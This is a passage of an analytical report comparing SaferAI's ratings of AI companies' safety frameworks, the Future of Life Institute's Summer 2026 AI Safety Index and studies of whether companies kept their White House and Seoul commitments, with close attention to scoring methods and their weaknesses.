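Criterion 2.1.1.1 concerns risk tolerance, the maximum risk a company is willing to accept. To score well, a company must clearly state its tolerance for every field of risk its framework covers. It could use economic damage for cyberattacks and number of deaths for biological weapons, but describing a scenario is enough.

xAI's framework contains an unusually concrete statement. Its threshold for misuse is "more than one hundred deaths", or damage above $1 billion, caused by weapons of mass destruction or by cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure. That is explicit, and the figures go beyond what the criterion requires. However, xAI also counts loss of control among its risks and sets no tolerance for it. Since the criterion applies to all risks, Stelling and colleagues gave xAI 50%.

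Meta got 75%. Instead of giving figures, it describes the catastrophic outcomes it must strive to prevent in each field, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams. Google DeepMind got 10%. Its thresholds mark a "heightened risk of severe harm", but it doesn't define "heightened risk" or "severe harm", and it sets no explicit limit for its misalignment thresholds because it considers them exploratory.

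Meta's list of harms is arguably not a risk tolerance, because it doesn't say how likely a catastrophe the company would accept. SaferAI addresses this under its next criterion, which requires a tolerance that combines severity with probability. No company scored above 10%. OpenAI got 10% for defining severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, though it gave no probability. Meta got the same score for saying it hoped its publication would encourage research on quantifying risks. Since a definition of severity and a stated hope earned the same score, the bottom of the scale is less precise than its small steps suggest.

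The remaining criteria on tolerance cover how a company set it, such as whether it sought outside guidance, and almost every company scored zero on them. Meta's 75% therefore falls to 22% for risk tolerance as a whole, which is still the highest of the twelve. Meta scored 27% for the dimension and 21% overall.

### The scores

| Company | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Overall |
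|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% | 16% |
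| Magic | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% | 18% |

Anthropic's lead over OpenAI means very little. A criterion of average weight counts for about 1.5% of the total, so moving one score from 25% to 50% changes the overall result by roughly 0.4 points, and three such changes would close the gap. SaferAI's own figures have shifted by that much. In July 2025 it scored Anthropic at 35% and Meta at 22%, each a point higher, although Stelling and colleagues mention only xAI and Google DeepMind as having changed their frameworks during the analysis. The gap between the top two and the rest means more, because a great many borderline decisions would have to change to bring Google DeepMind level with OpenAI.

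The companies do fairly well at setting out how they decide whether to go ahead with a model, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50%. They do very badly at looking for dangers they haven't already thought of. Nine score zero and the other three score no more than 10%, although the first version of OpenAI's framework assigned a team to find new categories of risk.

Measures against loss of control score nearly as low, with a median of 6%. Google DeepMind, for example, says that it is "actively researching approaches" to its most worrying level of misalignment. Readers can't tell from this what the company would do if a model reached that level next month, though the statement may well be an honest account of the science.

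Independent checks are also rare. Seven of the twelve companies score zero on internal audit. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk is zero, and only Anthropic, with its Responsible Scaling Officer, scores above 25%. All twelve score zero on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report.

These scores show that METR's list can include very weak commitments. METR credits nine frameworks with rules on when to test, but SaferAI gave seven of the twelve companies 10% or less on the frequency of tests, so at least four of METR's nine scored that low. The two groups also disagree about halting. METR finds conditions for halting development in Google DeepMind's framework and not in xAI's, while SaferAI gave xAI 50%, the joint highest score for a halting policy, and Google DeepMind 25% at most. xAI's commitment is that it "may temporarily fully shut down the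 relevant system" in some circumstances, which METR could reasonably treat as a commitment about deployment rather than development. It is hard to see why SaferAI, given its rule about "may", rated that sentence as highly as OpenAI's promise to halt.

### The peer ceiling

SaferAI calculates a "peer ceiling" to answer the complaint that no company could meet its standard. This is the score an imaginary company would get if, for each criterion, it copied the best provision from any of the twelve companies.

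Suppose there are only two criteria, equally weighted. One company scores 75% and 10%, which averages 42.5%. Another scores 10% and 50%, which averages 30%. The best score on the first criterion is 75% and the best on the second is 50%, so the peer ceiling is 62.5%, well above either company's average.

With the real scores, the ceiling is 54%, three times the median. It is highest in governance, at 75%, followed by treatment at 54%, identification at 47%, and analysis and evaluation at 39%. The study also gives 28% for analysis and evaluation, which would lower the overall ceiling to 51%, but that figure can't be right because OpenAI alone scores 28% there and other developers beat it on several criteria. For example, G42 scores 90% on describing how secure a model must be, compared with OpenAI's 10%.

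Stelling and colleagues sensibly use these numbers to distinguish two possible reasons for low scores. Banks, airlines and nuclear operators have had risk committees and internal auditors for decades, so a company that lacks them has probably chosen not to adopt them. In analysis and evaluation, even the best provisions are poor, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to calculate an acceptable probability of losing control of an AI system. However, a different researcher gave the first scores in governance, so the higher ceiling there could also come from more generous scoring. The median in governance is similar to the others, which is evidence against that explanation but doesn't rule it out.

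The ceiling is weaker evidence of what a company could achieve. Each of these provisions has been written by at least one company, but no company has written them all, let alone carried them out together. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score belongs to a company outside the five that SaferAI considers the leading developers. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that such companies may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to keep them. Taking the highest of twelve scores on each criterion also favors scores that were too generous by mistake, so some of the gap between 18% and 54% is probably error.

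### Detail without quality

SaferAI scores whether a framework contains a commitment and how detailed it is, but not whether the commitment is good. A company could score well even if it set clearly defined thresholds too high to catch a dangerous model in time, or hired incompetent auditors.

On testing frequency, Anthropic scored 100% because it specified both a fixed interval, which it had lengthened to six months, and an amount of extra computing after which it would test again. Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored 90% for promising to test every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold, even though its interval was half as long. Naver's models may be less dangerous and need less testing, but the score doesn't depend on that either.

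Stelling and colleagues concede the point but say that judging quality would take internal documents and evidence on how well the safeguards work, which outsiders don't have. They also concede that a company may do more or less than it writes down. For example, xAI released its Grok 4 model without a system card, despite a commitment in its framework to share test results. The researchers argue that the criteria cover practices that companies ought to document publicly, so a low score means that the framework, as written, probably describes inadequate risk management.

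That is a fair defence of the low scores, but it does little to justify the high ones, since a detailed promise can still be bad or empty. The grading system also rewards companies for taking on legal risk. Under SB 53, a company can face a fine of up to $1 million for violating its own framework, so writing "may" is legally safer than writing "will". Stelling and colleagues reply that frameworks exist to make companies accountable in this way.

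### A standard from aviation and nuclear power

SaferAI based its criteria on an earlier paper that drew on established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, co-wrote both that paper and the study, so the criteria also reflect SaferAI's own reading of what those industries do.

Aviation engineers can estimate how often a part will fail because they have decades of accidents and part failures to learn from. No comparable record exists for AI-assisted pandemics, so a company that refuses to invent a probability for one may be showing good judgment.

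Stelling and colleagues call the standard aspirational and accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They chose it anyway because regulators, investors and the public may expect the same assurance from AI companies as from other dangerous industries. They also argue that if some of the harms would be irreversible, AI companies can't learn from accidents as airlines did, and have to do more of their thinking beforehand.

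This is a persuasive reason to demand forethought, but it doesn't supply the missing numbers. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing companies than as exam marks, where 34% would be a fail. They can also help identify criteria on which a company lags behind its peers for no good reason, such as appointing an internal auditor, which doesn't require data on past accidents.

### SaferAI and G42

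G42, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, came third, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI had helped to write its framework.

The study discloses this in footnotes, and anyone can check G42's scores against the published passages. Two researchers reviewed every score for consistency. But these protections apply to all twelve companies, and the description of the scoring process includes no extra ones for G42, such as an outside scorer.

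G42 owes its third place entirely to governance. Its average on the other three dimensions is lower than Meta's, and if it had scored 25% on governance, as Microsoft did, it would have tied with Meta overall. Some of its governance scores are easy to justify. It earned 90% for having a named committee of executives to oversee AI risk, and another 90% for promising annual external audits. But SaferAI gave it only 25% on internal audit, because G42's auditors would check compliance with the policy without assessing whether the safeguards work.

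So the scores are probably defensible. The more likely problem is that a company with SaferAI's help would naturally write the sort of framework that SaferAI's criteria reward, even if the scorers are honest. This also affects the peer ceiling, since without G42 the best score for a management risk committee would be Meta's 25%. When SaferAI cites the ceiling as proof of what the industry can already do, it is relying partly on a document it helped produce.

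### After Anthropic's rewrite

The scores in the table describe Anthropic's framework as of May 2025. In February 2026 the company replaced it with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which dropped the promise to pause regardless of what competitors did. Stelling and colleagues mention the change but don't score it. They credit Anthropic for explaining its reasons at length, which xAI and Google DeepMind had not done when they loosened their own frameworks.

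Anthropic's change to its halting policy, the most famous change to any safety framework, might barely affect the company's SaferAI score. Anthropic had scored 50% for that policy, and if the criterion has an average weight, falling to zero would lower its overall score by less than one point. The company might even regain some points, because its newer policy allows an external reviewer to publish criticism of its risk reports. All twelve companies had scored zero on leaving outside evaluators free to report what they find.

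The form of the document has changed too. Williams and Freund describe the old policy as pairing capability levels with required protections, which suits a rater looking for matched thresholds. The new one leaves much of the detail to the roadmap and the risk reports, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps that arrangement. SaferAI stopped reading such companion documents when it narrowed its ratings to the frameworks, so it would have to widen its scope again or mark Anthropic down for leaving out information that the company has published elsewhere.

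The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which covers evidence up to 3 June, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller versions of their safety frameworks, but that these sometimes still lacked quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear authority over decisions. SaferAI had found the same gaps, but the two assessments are not fully independent because the institute has used some of SaferAI's indicators in its index.

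## How the AI Safety Index grades companies

The Future of Life Institute relies on its graders' discretion, whereas SaferAI uses narrow criteria to limit it. For its AI Safety Index, the institute compiles extensive evidence about each company and asks a panel of outside experts to assign letter grades. A two-page summary of the *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes the aim as "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards". Letter grades suit that aim because most people are familiar with them. The highest grade in the Summer 2026 edition, published in July, was a C+.

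### From evidence to a letter

The panel grades nine companies in the full report of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute chose them mainly from the 11 April 2026 standings on Arena, a public ranking of AI models. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia, which is presumably why it included Mistral, the only European developer of the nine. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten, but the institute kept it for one more edition.

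The 37 indicators fall into six domains:

- Risk assessment (six indicators) covers how the company tests its main model for dangers and whether outsiders test it too.
- Current harms (nine) covers results on public safety tests, privacy and watermarks. The institute added serious incidents and military use in 2026.
- Safety frameworks (four) covers the published policies that SaferAI also rates.
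- Existential safety (four) covers plans and research for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
- Governance and accountability (four) covers the company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers.
- Information sharing (ten) ranges from publishing a model's standing instructions to the company's position on proposed laws.

These domains cover all four things a rater might judge. Publishing a model's instructions is disclosure, a safety framework contains promises, retaliation against a whistleblower is conduct, and a test result is evidence about the model itself. Because the overall grade averages the domains, a company can partly make up for its model's low scores with candid disclosure.

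The institute's staff collected evidence until 3 June from system cards, research papers, policies, interviews and news reports. On 20 April they also emailed each company a survey, which has 35 questions according to the method section and 34 according to the survey. They then compiled their findings on each indicator for each company into grading sheets. The sheets take up 85 pages of the report, so readers can see the same evidence the panel saw.

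In OpenAI's entry under existential safety, for example, the index's staff quoted the company's conditional promise to halt development, described how it uses one model to monitor the coding agents its employees use, counted 28 pieces of safety research since 2023, and noted a $7.5 million contribution to a fund for outside researchers. They found no plan from OpenAI or any other company that quantified the risk of losing control. The reviewers read this alongside a short grading scale, on which an A requires a comprehensive strategy with quantitative safeguards, a D is for vague or incomplete plans, and an F means no credible strategy. Each reviewer gives one letter grade for the whole domain and can add comments. OpenAI's grades averaged D+.

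The grading scale is only a loose guide. Reviewers said that even Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had "no explicit safety strategy", which seems to fit an F, but they ranked these companies above the rest for their research and their support for outside researchers.

The institute converts the letter grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F, and averages them within each domain. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores, so each domain counts equally, whether it has four indicators or ten. Indicators within a domain have no fixed weights, and a reviewer could let a single one decide the grade. Reviewers grade only the domains they know about.

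This freedom lets the panel mark down a detailed policy because it is a bad one, which SaferAI's scorers can't do. It also makes the grades hard to explain. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B- in the edition after the company gave up its unconditional promise to pause, although one reviewer thought this retreat had undermined every company's framework. Perhaps the other reviewers gave more weight to Anthropic's new provisions for outside review. The panel also treated military work unevenly. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all dropped earlier bans on military use, and xAI and Mistral were seeking defence work, but the reviewers explicitly weighed the subject only for Anthropic.

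The institute acknowledges a tension between letting experts choose their own weights and keeping them consistent.

### The Summer 2026 grades

| Company | Overall | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
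| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The report's text doesn't always match its results table. The text gives OpenAI a C+, but the table shows a C and marks it as a downgrade. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also gives a C. The text says no company exceeded a C- in existential safety, but in the table none exceeded a D+. The table is more reliable in both cases because its letter grades match the scores.

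The gaps between the first four companies are large. Anthropic leads OpenAI by 0.38, more than a full step on the letter scale, and Google DeepMind leads Meta by 0.69. The fifth and sixth companies are effectively tied.

The letter grades depend on a rounding rule. The institute rounds down, so a company needs 2.7 for a B- and 2.69 would earn a C+. If it rounded to the nearest letter, Anthropic would have a B-, OpenAI would have a C+, xAI and DeepSeek would pass with a D-, and only Mistral would fail. Both methods are normal, but under the second, two of the report's headline findings would no longer be true, that nobody beat a C+ and that one company each from America, China and Europe failed.

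### OpenAI's downgrade

The institute has published four editions. In the first, in late 2024, seven reviewers graded six companies. Anthropic got a C, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a D+. The later editions are easier to compare because the institute kept most of the indicators the same. The scores below come from the Summer 2025 and Winter 2025 editions of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* and from the 2026 report.

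| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| xAI | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |

Anthropic has led every edition, and its score has hardly changed in a year. Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's scores rose in late 2025 and then lost a little of that gain. xAI's score changed the most, falling by nearly half.

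OpenAI's downgrade reflects a very small change in its score. A C+ begins at 2.3, and OpenAI's score fell from 2.31 in December 2025 to 2.28 in July 2026. Google DeepMind's score fell by more than twice as much, but the company kept its C.

Raising two or three individual grades from C to C+ would have kept OpenAI at a C+ overall. If four reviewers graded each of the six domains, there were 24 grades, and each such change would have added 0.3 to one grade and 0.0125 to the overall score. Two changes would have been enough. If all seven reviewers graded every domain, it would have taken about three changes out of 42.

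The panel also changed between the two editions. Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT and Jessica Newman of Berkeley left, and Robert Trager of Oxford joined. On a panel of seven, one member who grades a single step lower than a predecessor in every domain reduces the overall score by about 0.04, which is more than OpenAI lost. There is no sign that Trager graded harshly, but the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether he did, or whether the reviewers behind OpenAI's C broadly agreed or differed sharply. The transparency index shows how far its reviewers agreed, and the institute could do the same by publishing the range of grades in each domain without naming anyone.

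The domain grades are more informative than the overall letter about what changed at OpenAI. The company fell two steps in risk assessment, from a B to a C+. That is a drop of more than 0.3, too large to be explained by one reviewer's change of mood. Anthropic also fell two steps. Reviewers complained that no company had run an experiment, called a human uplift trial, to test whether the model under assessment makes people better at causing harm, and that almost no company got a properly independent review of its tests. OpenAI also fell a step in governance and in information sharing, but rose a step in current harms and in existential safety.

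### What the survey adds

The survey covers topics on which companies usually publish little, with 16 questions on whistleblowing, six on outside testing before release, three on models the company uses internally, and nine on safety teams and frameworks. Companies can skip questions, and the institute publishes the answers in full after grading.

For Winter 2025, five of eight companies answered: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai, a Chinese developer formerly called Zhipu AI. The Future of Life Institute listed this as progress for Anthropic and Google DeepMind and told Meta to do the same. Meta answered in 2026, but xAI, which had answered since the first edition, did not, and neither did Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek or Mistral.

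Companies' survey answers make the most difference on whistleblowing. The staff of the Future of Life Institute rate whistleblowing policies themselves, giving up to ten points on each of 29 items, or zero if they find no information. Google DeepMind has no public policy beyond a section of Google's code of conduct, but it described its policy in the survey. Google averaged 5.6 points per item, close to Anthropic (5.7) and OpenAI (5.4), which both publish their policies. Meta keeps its full policy private but also described it in the survey, and it scored 4.7. No other company scored above 1.0, and xAI reached 1.0 only because the staff reused its answers from the winter.

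Even the better policies score poorly on some items. No company measures how well its whistleblowing system works or has an outsider certify it. Anthropic scored full marks for protecting people who report breaches of its safety framework, but zero on whether it promises to acknowledge a report within seven days. OpenAI did make that promise. It also told the institute that it uses non-disparagement clauses only in specific cases, where the company and the employee agree not to criticise each other.

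In 2026 the institute added a question about how independent a company's outside testers are. OpenAI said that the American and British government institutes and METR have no financial ties to it. It did not say this of Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio, but it said that none of them had any part in its governance. Google DeepMind said that it pays its testers but that payment never depends on their conclusions. Both companies have the final say over which findings appear in their system cards.

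OpenAI also admitted that outsiders had finished testing its latest model only after many of its own staff were already using it, and that it had no written policy requiring it to tell the authorities if a model exceeded its limit for unacceptable risk. The institute's recommendations to OpenAI include fixing both. Candid answers give the panel something to criticise, which may be one reason for a company not to take part.

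Nobody checks the companies' survey answers. The institute says it must assume companies' official reports are truthful, and it calls this a significant limitation. It has also made small mistakes in handling the survey, which readers can find only because it publishes so much of its evidence. Google DeepMind answered that it had fully implemented its safety framework, but the grading sheet lists implementation as "in progress". Elsewhere, the published table seems to attribute to OpenAI an answer that Google DeepMind wrote about its own Gemini 3.1 Pro.

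### The institute's own campaigns

The most obvious objection to the index is that its sponsor, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns on AI and wants something from the companies. Two of the 37 indicators reward companies for cooperating with the institute, one for answering its survey and the other for endorsing the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable.

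In its Winter 2025 report, the Future of Life Institute says that it issued this statement. In the 2026 grading sheets, it describes the statement as an open letter endorsed by a broad coalition and doesn't mention its own role. It should have disclosed that role there too, because an organisation that asks companies to sign something and then grades them on whether they signed has a conflict of interest, even if the cause is good.

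The survey indicator is easier to defend because answering gives the public new information. But a company can gain from it twice, once for answering and again when its answers improve its grade for whistleblowing or outside testing. The statement indicator fits poorly under information sharing, since signing a call for a ban shares no information beyond the signature. The Future of Life Institute argues that an endorsement matters because it publicly commits the signatory to restraint. Many promises do that, but this one would require most of these companies to abandon a stated goal.

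If reviewers weighted all ten information-sharing indicators equally, each would count for one sixtieth of the overall score. Moving from an F to an A on one of these two indicators would add about 0.07, and on both about 0.13. That couldn't change the order of the top four companies, but it could decide a close case. Z.ai, which finished 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud, answered the survey, and its chief executive was the only company leader to sign the statement. Alibaba Cloud did neither. xAI missed a D- by 0.05, so answering the survey might have raised its grade from an F to a D-, but not answering can't explain most of the 0.52 fall in its score. Reviewers also cited reports that people had used xAI's Grok to make sexual images of real people, including minors.

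All this is hypothetical, because reviewers give one letter for the whole domain. Nobody, including the institute, can remove a criterion they dislike and recalculate the grade, as anyone can with SaferAI's ratings or the transparency index.

Signing did not help Z.ai much either. Its grade for information sharing fell from C- to D, while Anthropic came first in that domain even though none of its leaders had signed. The two indicators are a minor flaw in the index and probably had little effect on the grades.

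The institute's views have more influence through the design of the index. To earn an A for information sharing, a company must publicly advocate stronger safety standards, including in legislation. It can earn an F if its messaging undermines safety regulation. A company therefore risks a lower grade if it opposes a bill it considers badly written, or if its leaders sincerely believe that talk of catastrophe is overblown, as Mistral's seem to. Existential safety makes up a sixth of the grade. The institute concedes that leading governance frameworks don't explicitly address companies' strategies for it, but cites prominent researchers who think such planning is urgent.

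Without that domain, Anthropic would have a B- and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind would still have a C, and the first four companies would stay in the same order. So the institute's concern with extinction makes the industry look worse but has little effect on which companies rank highest.

The main safeguard against bias is the review panel. The institute says it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and left the grades to them. It gives them absolute standards so that they don't grade on a curve, and a summary of Chinese law so that they don't mark Chinese companies down merely for working under different rules. Reviewers can also comment on the method, and the institute printed one reviewer's criticism that the current harms domain was "not a fully representative assessment".

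The panel is independent of the companies, but the Future of Life Institute picks its members, and several share the institute's concerns. David Krueger of the University of Montreal initiated a well-known statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and Sneha Revanur runs Encode, a youth organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. On the web page for the 2026 edition, the institute quotes Krueger calling the companies' lack of progress on credible safety plans "scandalous". Its president, Max Tegmark, also speaks for the panel in the press, and told Fortune (2025) when the winter grades came out that reviewers had found the lack of a plan for superintelligence "kind of jarring". The institute admits that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgments. Adding a few reviewers who doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe would make the low grades more persuasive.

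Besides collecting documents, the institute's staff choose the companies and the indicators, decide which news reports go on the sheets, and score the whistleblowing policies before the panel grades them. None of this is improper, and most of it is open to inspection, but only the last step, the panel's grading, can be called independent.

### Material from SaferAI and AI Lab Watch

Much of the index draws on other people's research. Its four indicators for safety frameworks are SaferAI's four dimensions, with the same names. SaferAI also supplied evidence it had gathered for its own ratings, but the Future of Life Institute's panel did the grading.

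The panel was more generous than SaferAI. Anthropic's framework got 34% from SaferAI and a B- from the panel, and OpenAI's got 33% and a C+. The two groups read different versions of Anthropic's policy, but OpenAI's had not changed since April 2025, so the difference in OpenAI's grades comes mostly from the groups' standards. The panel also graded companies with no framework. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, partly because reviewers gave them credit for having dedicated safety teams. DeepSeek, which had signed the same Chinese industry commitments as those two, got an F.

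For existential safety, the institute used a list of technical safety research from Zach Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch. The staff extended the list from July 2025 to the end of May 2026 and added the five companies he hadn't covered. The extended list has 46 publications since 2023 from Anthropic, 40 from Google DeepMind, 28 from OpenAI, nine from Meta, four from Alibaba Cloud and none from the other four companies. The count doesn't measure quality, and the panel evidently didn't follow it closely, since OpenAI got a higher grade than Google DeepMind.

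The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders who want to raise concerns, helped research companies' whistleblowing policies. The results on current harms come partly from benchmarks run by Stanford and the Center for AI Safety.

Borrowing of this kind is sensible because it saves raters from each reading the same frameworks from scratch. But if SaferAI overlooked a passage in a company's framework, the institute's reviewers might never see it, and the two raters would then seem to confirm each other's mistake.

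## Whether companies kept their White House and Seoul promises

AI companies' promises to governments in 2023 and 2024 were so loosely worded that anyone checking them must first decide what keeping them would involve. Much of the argument over the AI Safety Index is about whose standards it applies, and the same argument can arise here even though the companies accepted the standard by signing.

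### From a promise to a checkable item

In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from fifteen AI companies, and Apple signed in July 2024. The third commitment was to invest in security for unreleased model weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split it into three indicators using phrases from the White House text. One indicator is limiting access to weights to "those whose job function requires it". To meet it, a company needed a public document stating that it restricts access to the weights specifically, not just to data or code. Anthropic had described its access controls without saying that they covered weights, so it scored zero on this indicator.

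This procedure changes the promise slightly. The White House text calls for a "robust" programme to detect insider threats, but the criterion only requires a programme to exist, presumably because outsiders can't judge how robust it is. The procedure also requires published evidence, which the companies mostly hadn't promised to provide.

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are more specific. Sixteen companies promised to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, in France. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) lists as the second commitment setting thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless the company adequately reduced them. A reader can check whether a framework appeared by the deadline, whether it contains thresholds, and whether anyone could tell that a model had crossed one. The first check is simple, but the last takes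 the kind of judgment that SaferAI's scorers exercise. Under the text, companies "will" set thresholds but "should" explain how they chose them, so a company that publishes thresholds without an explanation has done less than the text recommends but hasn't clearly broken a promise.

### A rapid review in 2023

Researchers had tried this approach before either study of promises. On 27 October 2023, days before its AI Safety Summit, the British government published 42 recommended practices for developers. Six companies released their safety policies the same day at the government's request. *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, a team of fifteen led from Cambridge, compared the policies with the practices. It gave a policy two points for each practice it met, one for each it "maybe" met and none for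 each it failed to meet.

Anthropic scored 82%, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75% each, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%. At least two people checked each score, and the team published a spreadsheet where readers could enter their own scores and see the totals change.

Later studies kept the review's basic design, in which researchers award points for each item in a government document. However, the companies had never promised to follow the list, which came out that day, so the review didn't measure whether they kept promises. Its scores partly reflected how well the companies had understood the government's questions. Anthropic lost most of its points on auditing training data, apparently because it thought the government was asking only about users' data. The middle score is also ambiguous, since "maybe" could mean that a company had done half of what the government wanted or that the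 scorer couldn't tell.

### Scores for the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues removed the middle score by turning the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They applied these to 16 companies, using what each had published by the end of 2024. Two of the four researchers, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, also work on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which uses a similar method. Two people independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 76%, compared with 89% in the latest transparency index, and the team attributes much of the disagreement to the commitments' vague wording.

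The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Amazon and Meta each scored 67%, and Apple came last with 13%. The top six were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety.

| Commitment | Average score | Companies scoring zero |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarks and other signs that content is AI-made | 92% | 1 |
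| Public reporting on models | 64% | 0 |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | 0 |
| Sharing information on risks | 53% | 0 |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its dangers) | 35% | 6 |
| Using AI for society's greatest challenges | 35% | 5 |
| Rewarding outsiders who find flaws | 34% | 8 |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% | 11 or 10 |

Watermarking has the highest score mainly because half the companies made no models that produce sound or images, and the researchers gave them the points anyway. Anthropic got four of its 24 points this way. The eight companies that did make such models still averaged 84%. Without this commitment, the overall average would fall to 47%.

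Weight security has two averages because the study gives Palantir, a data analysis company, two different scores for it. The text lists Palantir among the companies with zero, while the table of scores gives it full marks. The overall average of 53% uses the full marks. Using zero would lower that average by less than a percentage point, though Palantir's overall score would fall from 47% to 37%.

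The indicators also vary greatly in difficulty. All 16 companies earned a point for joining a forum on safety standards, because all belonged to the same government consortium. None earned the point for helping citizens understand AI, which required a sustained programme covering the technology's nature, capabilities, limitations and impact. So an average of 53% doesn't mean companies kept about half their promises. The ranking is more informative than the average, because every company faced the same mixture of easy and hard indicators.

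### Conduct or evidence of conduct

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have kept a commitment without publishing any proof. Only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. It also had the highest average score apart from watermarking, as one would expect if the scores partly reflect how much reason companies had to publish. Low scores are hardest to interpret for security, because a company that protects its model weights well may not want to explain how.

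A point is better evidence than a zero, but it still depends on what the company says about itself, because the researchers excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They also gave credit for helpful steps even when the company's other actions undermined those steps. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

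The study therefore measures published evidence of conduct. The researchers defend this because the companies made the promises publicly and control what they publish. That is a good reason to expect more disclosure, but a missing document doesn't show that a company broke its promise.

In December 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, wrote to all 27 signatories of a separate accord on AI and elections, signed in Munich that February. It asked those that had also signed the White House commitments about both agreements. It also wrote to Palantir, which had signed only the White House commitments. However, the ratings in its *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) cover only the election accord.

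Twelve of the 27 companies replied to the nonprofit. US Senator Mark Warner had asked about the same accord in May and got some information from 85% of the companies, which suggests that companies are more likely to answer a senator than a nonprofit.

The Brennan Center published the replies in a file that opens with Amazon's, sent by Schrantz (2025). Amazon wrote at length about encrypting customers' data but didn't say how it protected its own model weights. Google went through the White House commitments one by one. Microsoft described only its work on elections. Palantir said it had "limited exposure" to the problem of protecting weights because it didn't focus on building foundation models. Its reply supports the complaint by Wang and colleagues that the White House asked the same things of very different businesses.

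Inflection, a start-up, answered that it encrypted its weights and let only authorised staff handle them, after extra background checks. If that was true, its score of zero for weight security reflects what it had published rather than what it did. But Inflection also admitted that it was still "exploring ways" to have independent experts evaluate its models, a year and a half after promising outside testing. It had no formal watermarking system, but Wang and colleagues gave it full marks for watermarking because it made no audio or visual models.

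Asking companies directly can therefore produce both good news they haven't published and admissions they would be unlikely to put on their websites. But nobody checks the answers. The Brennan Center says in *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) that it assumed good faith and took the companies' claims as true. It used a single rating for "commitment not met or no information provided", and 65.5% of those ratings went to companies that hadn't submitted a report, so a company could improve its rating just by submitting one.

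It is also unclear how many companies still consider themselves bound by the White House commitments. The Trump administration revoked Biden's executive order on AI but didn't cancel the commitments. As Trump prepared to return to office, FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* reported that only some of the 16 companies explicitly said they would keep the commitments.

### The Seoul Tracker

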